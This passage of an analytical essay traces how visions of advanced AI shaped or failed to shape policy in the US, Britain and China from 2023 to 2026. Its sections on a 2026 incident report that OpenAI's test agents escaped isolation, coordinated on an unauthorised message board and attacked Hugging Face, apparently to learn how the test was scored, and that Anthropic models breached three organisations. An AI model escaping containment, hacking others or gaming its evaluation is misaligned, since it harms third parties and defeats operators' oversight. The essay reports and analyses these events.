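| Use by government | Faster approval and purchasing | Told agencies to give suitable staff access to leading language models |

The closest textual match concerns testing. OpenAI proposed checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In June the Commerce Department told the renamed institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to look for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors" in adversaries' systems, and the plan repeated the phrases. They may have come from OpenAI, or from security officials, who had spoken the same way for years about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The lack of any credit to OpenAI does not show that the phrases came from elsewhere, because the science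 office had asked every respondent to agree to reuse without attribution.

OpenAI took at least some of its ideas on finance from the administration. It introduced loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees as solutions "already proposed by this Administration". A company that repeats a government's own ideas will later appear to have influenced it. OpenAI's failures are more informative about its influence. It lost on the three-tier rule and got nothing in writing on copyright, which mattered a great deal to its business. The administration adopted what fitted its existing aims of building more, exporting more and regulating less.

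The plan came with no money. OpenAI kept asking for help with infrastructure and centred its argument on electricity. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity. In October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan in a letter to the science office and called electricity "a strategic asset". It noted that the United States had added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while China had added 429, and asked for a larger tax credit for AI infrastructure. OpenAI's vision of abundance had become a request for more power stations, with competition from China as the reason for urgency. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* recounts that OpenAI also proposed a "Classified Stargate", privately funded data centres for secret government work.

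### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers, data and laboratories of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform for AI research. He compared this project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Commission had made the same comparison for a different goal. The department was to train models on scientific data and have AI agents test hypotheses, partly in robotic laboratories, to speed up work on energy, materials, medicine and national security. The department aimed to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Trump gave it 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem.

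Genesis is much closer to Amodei's essay than to Aschenbrenner's. Amodei had written that AI should be "a virtual biologist" that designs experiments and controls laboratory robots to run them, and Genesis applied a similar idea to the physical sciences. But the national laboratories had been writing reports on AI for science since 2020. In July 2024, before either essay on abundance appeared, the department had proposed a programme much like Genesis, and two senators had introduced a bill to give it $12 billion over five years. Companies were also already working with the laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI had brought together 1,500 of their scientists to try its models.

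Genesis had public money, though far less than the Manhattan Project, its model. Trump's order provided no new funds, but in December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or well over $30 billion today. Judged by uptake, Genesis went furthest of the American cases, since it brought an institution and a budget. It also owes the least to any vision of AGI. The department's scientists had their own plan, and public excitement about AI gave them an opportunity to carry it out.

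### Britain's growth plan

Within weeks of Labour's victory in July 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford, a technology investor, had been one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives in preparing for the Bletchley summit and had helped set up the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June 2023 he had told a television interviewer that within two years AI might help people make cyber or biological weapons that could kill many. In January 2025 he wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

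His 50 recommendations included special zones where developers could get planning permission and electricity faster, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, and a state unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government said it would act on all of them, and in June 2025 it set aside £2 billion for the plan, a larger direct commitment than the $320 million for Genesis. The first big supercomputer to open afterwards was the £225 million Isambard-AI in Bristol, which Sunak's government had announced in 2023.

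Kyle commissioned the plan before Altman and Amodei published their essays, so they can't explain it. Labour had campaigned on economic growth, and in 2021 Boris Johnson's government had already wanted to make Britain an AI superpower. Clifford turned that ambition into a list of actions a ministry could carry out, as the taskforce's founders had done with the warnings about frontier AI. He saw no conflict between growth and safety, and he recommended that the government keep funding the AI Safety Institute. Within a year the government had funded the growth plan but had not yet put the binding rules Labour had promised into a bill.

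## Proposals that governments refused

Governments have also rejected proposals based on visions of advanced AI. In the United States, people worried about catastrophe failed to get a pause in AI training, a federal licence for developers or a strict safety law in California. People who wanted AI to advance faster could not persuade Congress to ban state AI laws.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It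 quoted OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of their computing power, and added, "That point is now." More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

No laboratory paused its work as the letter asked. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, said in June that he had never expected anyone to agree and had wanted to put his view on record. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. Demis Hassabis later argued that a pause observed only by the signatories would be useless. He thought a long one could even be dangerous, because chips would keep improving and many more people could build powerful systems once it ended. Geoffrey Hinton criticized the letter, although he soon warned of similar dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Timnit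 Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper was cited in the letter, complained that the letter drew attention away from harm companies were already doing.

American officials objected to a pause mostly on grounds of competition. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee in April, Senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk was that rivals would "leap ahead" while the United States paused. All three witnesses agreed with him. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days". Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, thought a verifiable international pause "close to impossible" and doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to protect their models from theft. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also said that adversaries would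 not stop, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023).

Others accepted regulation but not a halt. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took this position in an interview that Fortune (2023) covered. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), said that only governments could make every team stop, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to do so.

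Rounds's objection would apply to a pause of any length and for any reason, so it is little help in judging this one. Matheny's objection was more damaging because the letter required verification without explaining who would verify the pause or how. The institute published its detailed policy proposals three weeks later.

Legislators in Brussels were more receptive. In an April statement from the European Parliament (2023), twelve members working on the AI Act rejected the letter's "more alarmist statements" but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules specifically for foundation models and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI. The rules and the summit both came within the year, although Rishi Sunak convened the summit. The EU had been arguing about general-purpose systems since 2021, so the letter probably only added urgency to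 that work.

By September 2023 the Future of Life Institute had changed its request. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for audits, registration of large concentrations of computing power, and licences for developers only after they had proved their systems safe. In it, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

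### A licence to train

Sam Altman had already proposed a licence in May. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
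2. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example of whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild.
3. Independent experts would audit whether it met the standards.

He said the easiest way to decide who needed a licence was to measure the computing power used to train a model, though he would prefer to base the decision on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a number for a computing threshold.

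Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and compared it to licensing nuclear power plants. The law firm Pillsbury lists him and three Democrats as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Matheny, who had dismissed the pause, had asked for a licensing regime in April. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the main opponent among the witnesses. She said that existing regulators could act sooner and that rules should address particular uses of AI. Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, which did not yet exist, and not for current models.

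In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page plan for licensing AI companies, which Congress never enacted. Under the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an independent body would license companies on condition that they tested models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. The plan was much broader than Altman's because it covered high-risk uses such as face recognition as well as sophisticated general-purpose models.

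The licensing proposal failed without a vote because its supporters lost interest. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls a "short-lived push" in which people focused on existential risk treated licensing as their standard recommendation for months. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, helped to organise two workshops in August 2023 on how such a system could work. The organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She now counts licensing among the proposals that rely too much on central control. Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted a licence to keep out competitors, which is possible, but Altman's proposed exemptions for smaller developers weaken the charge. Altman later changed his mind, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American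 leadership.

Governments adopted much of the rest of his list without the licence. Biden's executive order used a compute threshold five months later. Britain's institute tests whether models could copy themselves, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the bill used "safety" differently from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint was about harm from AI in ordinary use, such as discrimination, whereas SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous financial damage.

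In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers had five main duties:

- Before training, write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.
- Before release, assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable.
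- Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.
- Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.
- Let employees report dangers without retaliation.

Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a training run that used $100 million of computing power, that would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53, the law California passed instead.

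Wiener weakened the bill in August. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to regulators. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the attorney general could seek fines only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

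Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI said that the federal government should make such rules, although Congress had not acted on Altman's own proposal. An essay on the website of AEI, a free-market think tank, argued that the bill probably violated the First Amendment and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, but no court ever had to decide the question. Nathan Calvin, a supporter quoted in the same essay, said that safety standards would help an industry "hamstrung by a lack of public trust".

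The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

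A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes fewer duties. It kept published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but left out the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. This suggests that he vetoed the earlier bill more because of what it required of companies than because of his objection about size.

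### A ban on state AI laws

Accelerationists believe that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should do as little as possible to slow it. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known statement of this view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He argued that AI would save lives, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for deaths it would have prevented.

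The essay on AEI's website makes the case more carefully, through the economics of waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a society unsure about the future should favour caution, because waiting keeps its options open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that people who wait also give up returns in the meantime. For AI, a year's delay means a year without new medicines and growth. The essay concludes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should accept "even large existential risks". It is right that delay means giving up benefits, but its conclusion does not follow, since extinction would remove every later option, and Arrow and Fisher's argument for caution is strongest when a loss is irreversible.

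Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the industry's figures for the argument that one set of AI rules would be less costly than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

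House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which passed the House by a single vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the ban. Seventeen Republican governors and Dario Amodei had also opposed it. Amodei wanted a federal transparency rule first. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

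President Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

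The campaign may still have had an effect in Colorado. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law on AI, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits are only part of the explanation.

Congress has considered narrower and narrower versions of the ban. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would have overridden state rules on how companies build AI models, but not on how people use them (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers in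 only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Trahan revised the proposal. Her outline, released on 19 November, would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Congress to let states keep their authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

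Republicans are still divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, rejects even a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and the FRONTIER Act will expire in January unless someone reintroduces it.

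### Why they failed

Four explanations are worth testing against these cases.

| Proposal | Cost to organised interests | Disagreement among AI developers and researchers | No recent harm | No body to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | High for laboratories, which simply ignored it | Deep | Yes | Yes: nobody could verify it |
| Licence | OpenAI asked for it; IBM objected | Growing | Yes | Yes: it needed a new agency |
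| SB 1047 | High: most large developers opposed it | Deep | Yes | No: the attorney general could enforce it |
| Ban on state laws | High for states and musicians | Some: Amodei opposed it | No: existing harms helped its opponents | No: courts could enforce it |

Researchers disagreed in all four cases, but this can't have been decisive, because they disagreed just as strongly in 2023, when the EU agreed its rules for general-purpose models. The disagreement may have made refusal easier, since an official who disliked a proposal could always quote an eminent researcher against it.

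The lack of a recent disaster does not fully explain the refusals, since California passed SB 53 without one. The explanation was tested again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Members of Congress cited the attack when they announced a bill on tracking AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also create a federal licence for the organisations that assess developers, but not for the developers themselves. Milder versions of the pause and the licence are thus back on the agenda. But Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft before the attack,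 and none of these bills had become law by December.

The lack of a suitable body explains the refusals of the pause and the licence best. Both proposals required someone to inspect laboratories, and no government had staff who could do it at the time. The lack of a body does not explain the veto of SB 1047, because the attorney general could have enforced the bill.

The best explanation for the failure of the other two proposals is how much their opponents stood to lose. SB 1047 demanded much more of developers than SB 53 did, and the largest developers fought it harder. The comparison is imperfect because Newsom consulted a group of experts between the two bills. The proposed ban on state laws shows that AI companies do not always get their way. Many of them wanted it, but governors and the music industry would have lost from it, and some senators listened to them.

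### A popular call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Sankar's question about what would have changed after six months does not apply to this ban, because it would end only when these conditions were met. The statement does not specify who would decide whether they had been met.

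The signatories came from an unusually wide range of politics and professions. They included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry. By 2026 the statement had about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

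The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 per cent favoured the current fast and largely unregulated development. The institute had an interest in the result, and the 64 per cent combines people who would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe with people who would never accept it. Few respondents can have thought much about the question before, but the gap is too large for wording alone to explain.

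No government adopted the ban. Its closest legislative successor is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, a body that the earlier proposals lacked. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the department would issue permits for work on advanced AI and have full access to developers' data centres, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The sponsors' summary, which WLRN quotes, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That is closer to the usual definition of AGI, so the bill could forbid much more than most signatories of the statement had in mind.

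Public concern now carries more weight in Congress. In one November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he can veto any bill. Democrats will hold about 60 per cent of the House and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

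## Superintelligence in official language, 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's official name for AI, a year after campaigners began collecting signatures to ban superintelligence. The same day, he signed a safety accord with the leaders of six companies and promised never to "stifle" the technology. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

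Federal officials had started to restrict the most capable models before that attack. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and cybersecurity, which asked developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic then suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities.

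### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but between 11 and 13 July they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

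METR, the testing group, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026), an essay published four weeks earlier, had described it as a simple theft of the answer key.

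The attack gave officials a real example of AI systems getting past their operators' controls in pursuit of a goal, which safety researchers had predicted for years. But OpenAI had put these agents in a hacking test, and they attacked to understand the test. Their behaviour is poor evidence about whether a more capable system would try to take power from people, but better evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

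### Two texts about pace

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

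The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. It asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances. The letter did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague.

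The new letter's vagueness about timing helps explain why so many people signed. The 2023 pause letter had called on companies to stop training without saying how anyone would check that they had. The new letter called for the means of checking first and did not say when to use them, so an engineer who thought a slowdown premature could still sign, as could an executive whose company was training its next model.

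Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty that the signatories wanted governments to solve. Many developers had come to think that they might soon need to slow down, but any that did so alone would lose too much. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI returned the responsibility to the companies, calling on all the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

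Before the attack, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about the speed of government, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he published a more specific essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

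*Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, recounts Mark Zuckerberg's argument that a company could make AI safer by devoting most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement. The article proposes that Trump require every developer to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power this way. This rule would also slow the automation of AI research, though its stated purpose would be curing diseases.

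### How the word reached the White House

Trump began using the new name for AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used it at the UN Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Altman and Amodei also addressed the council that day, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of the technology's dangers.

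Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order that Trump signed. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, reports and websites. They may no longer "acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies. Laws, existing regulations and contracts keep their wording.

The order defines Super Intelligence as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under existing federal law. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, and much broader than the superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflected the capabilities praised in the order.

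This is an extreme case of the uptake of wording described earlier. The government adopted the vanguard's most important word, "superintelligence", but dropped its technical meaning and the warning attached to it. The order refers to "limitless opportunities" and does not mention danger. This use of the word also makes the original claim harder to state in official English, because an official who warns about superintelligence now has to explain that she doesn't mean tools such as the chatbot on the government's website.

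The most likely motive is public relations. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Trump's own explanation, that the word "artificial" undersells the technology, is also about its image.

### What the companies agreed to

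The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. It monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
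2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no common testing method. Some of the measures were already company practice or had been promised earlier, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

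The table compares the accord with the requests in the employees' letter and Amodei's essay. It also includes an antitrust exemption that, according to Townhall, the industry had sought. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to slow down could be prosecuted for collusion.

| Request | Who made it | What the accord contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Employees' letter | Nothing | Left out |
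| Outside evaluators working inside companies | Amodei | An external auditor or evaluator, with no promise of a permanent place inside | Weakened |
| Coordination between companies on the pace of progress | Amodei | Meetings on safety standards, with nothing about pace | Weakened |
| Global cooperation | Amodei | Nothing; the government agreed separately on talks with China | Left out |
| Antitrust exemption | Industry | Nothing | Left out |

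None of the requests was adopted unchanged. Townhall treated the accord as having embedded evaluators inside the laboratories and proposed giving them extra work, but the published wording requires only an outside auditor or evaluator. An annual visit from an accountant could meet that requirement. The companies also accepted terms that were not the main request of either text, such as the board committees and the promise about hacking.

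According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said that day that he would not hold back something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. In a television interview within hours of the signing, Altman said that OpenAI was already pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The company had just halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The accord lets a developer slow down whenever it likes but does not require its competitors to do the same.

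The accord led to some organisation. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Members of the administration's AI task force later met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. With these dates, unlike with the accord alone, it is possible to tell whether a company has broken its word, but the government still has no way to punish a company that does.

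### Warnings or incidents?

Either the developers' warnings or the summer's attacks could have opened the policy window of September 2026. If the attacks opened it, we would expect official measures to follow them closely, concentrate on hacking, and lose momentum when the attacks leave the news. If the warnings opened it, we would expect officials to have acted earlier, with measures that address dangers that have not yet occurred, especially AI systems that build their own successors.

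The attack on Hugging Face cannot have caused the restrictions of June and early July, which came before it. But the restrictions are only weak evidence that warnings had an influence, because the June order was about cybersecurity. Officials were reacting to what models could already do to computer systems, and needed no theory of superintelligence to do so.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay online by 11 July, gives some idea of what policymakers were thinking about before the attack. Its author runs CeSIA, a French organisation that tries to persuade officials that AI could cause a catastrophe. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search misses people who describe the same fear differently, but the gap is large.

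The American Congress was further along. By the essay's count, 40 members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. The author thought only about three of them would push for safety at some personal sacrifice. He credited the release of Fable 5 with opening "a brief window of attention". He also listed "nothing legible has happened yet" among the reasons for low awareness, but something legible did happen within days.

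The accord's wording also fits the attacks better. It contains a promise that models will not break into other systems, but nothing about automated AI research, the employees' main concern. But the structure around the hacking clause did not come from the attacks. The ideas behind it were already available when the White House needed something to sign. Internal controls and outside reviews had been part of company safety policies for years, and Illinois had enacted its audit requirement on 6 July. "Alignment", meaning whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend, is a term from the safety community.

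An election was also five weeks away. Rugaber and his colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and Trump talked for part of it about the unpopularity of data centres. He said the companies would support local schools or help reduce energy costs. Public anxiety explains why he wanted a visible agreement in September, and one that did not slow construction.

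The attacks and the election therefore explain the timing better than the developers' texts do. The community's earlier work shaped the remedy, but officials did not adopt its newest idea, a deliberate limit on the pace of progress. A year without attacks would test this interpretation. The warnings would deserve more credit if officials still extended the audits to automated research, and less if the deadlines slipped.

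### China keeps its own word

On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In May they had held their first official discussions since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

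The incident channel is the closest any government came in September to the international effort in the employees' letter. It still falls far short, because an emergency telephone line does not limit what anyone builds. Four days later, Trump played down even this much cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Beijing had little reason to adopt an American slogan, and it already had a state-written vision of AI. The 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In August 2025 the State Council added the "AI Plus" programme to apply AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are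 for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

These are targets for industry and adoption. An official can measure progress towards them without deciding whether any machine is generally intelligent. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build AGI, but that goal has not become the organising idea of national policy. In the United States, by contrast, the government first adopted a word from the developers' circle, with a definition due later.

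Chinese official documents discuss the risk of losing control over AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is non-binding guidance, and it includes this danger in a long list of risks, among them biased data, leaks and misuse.

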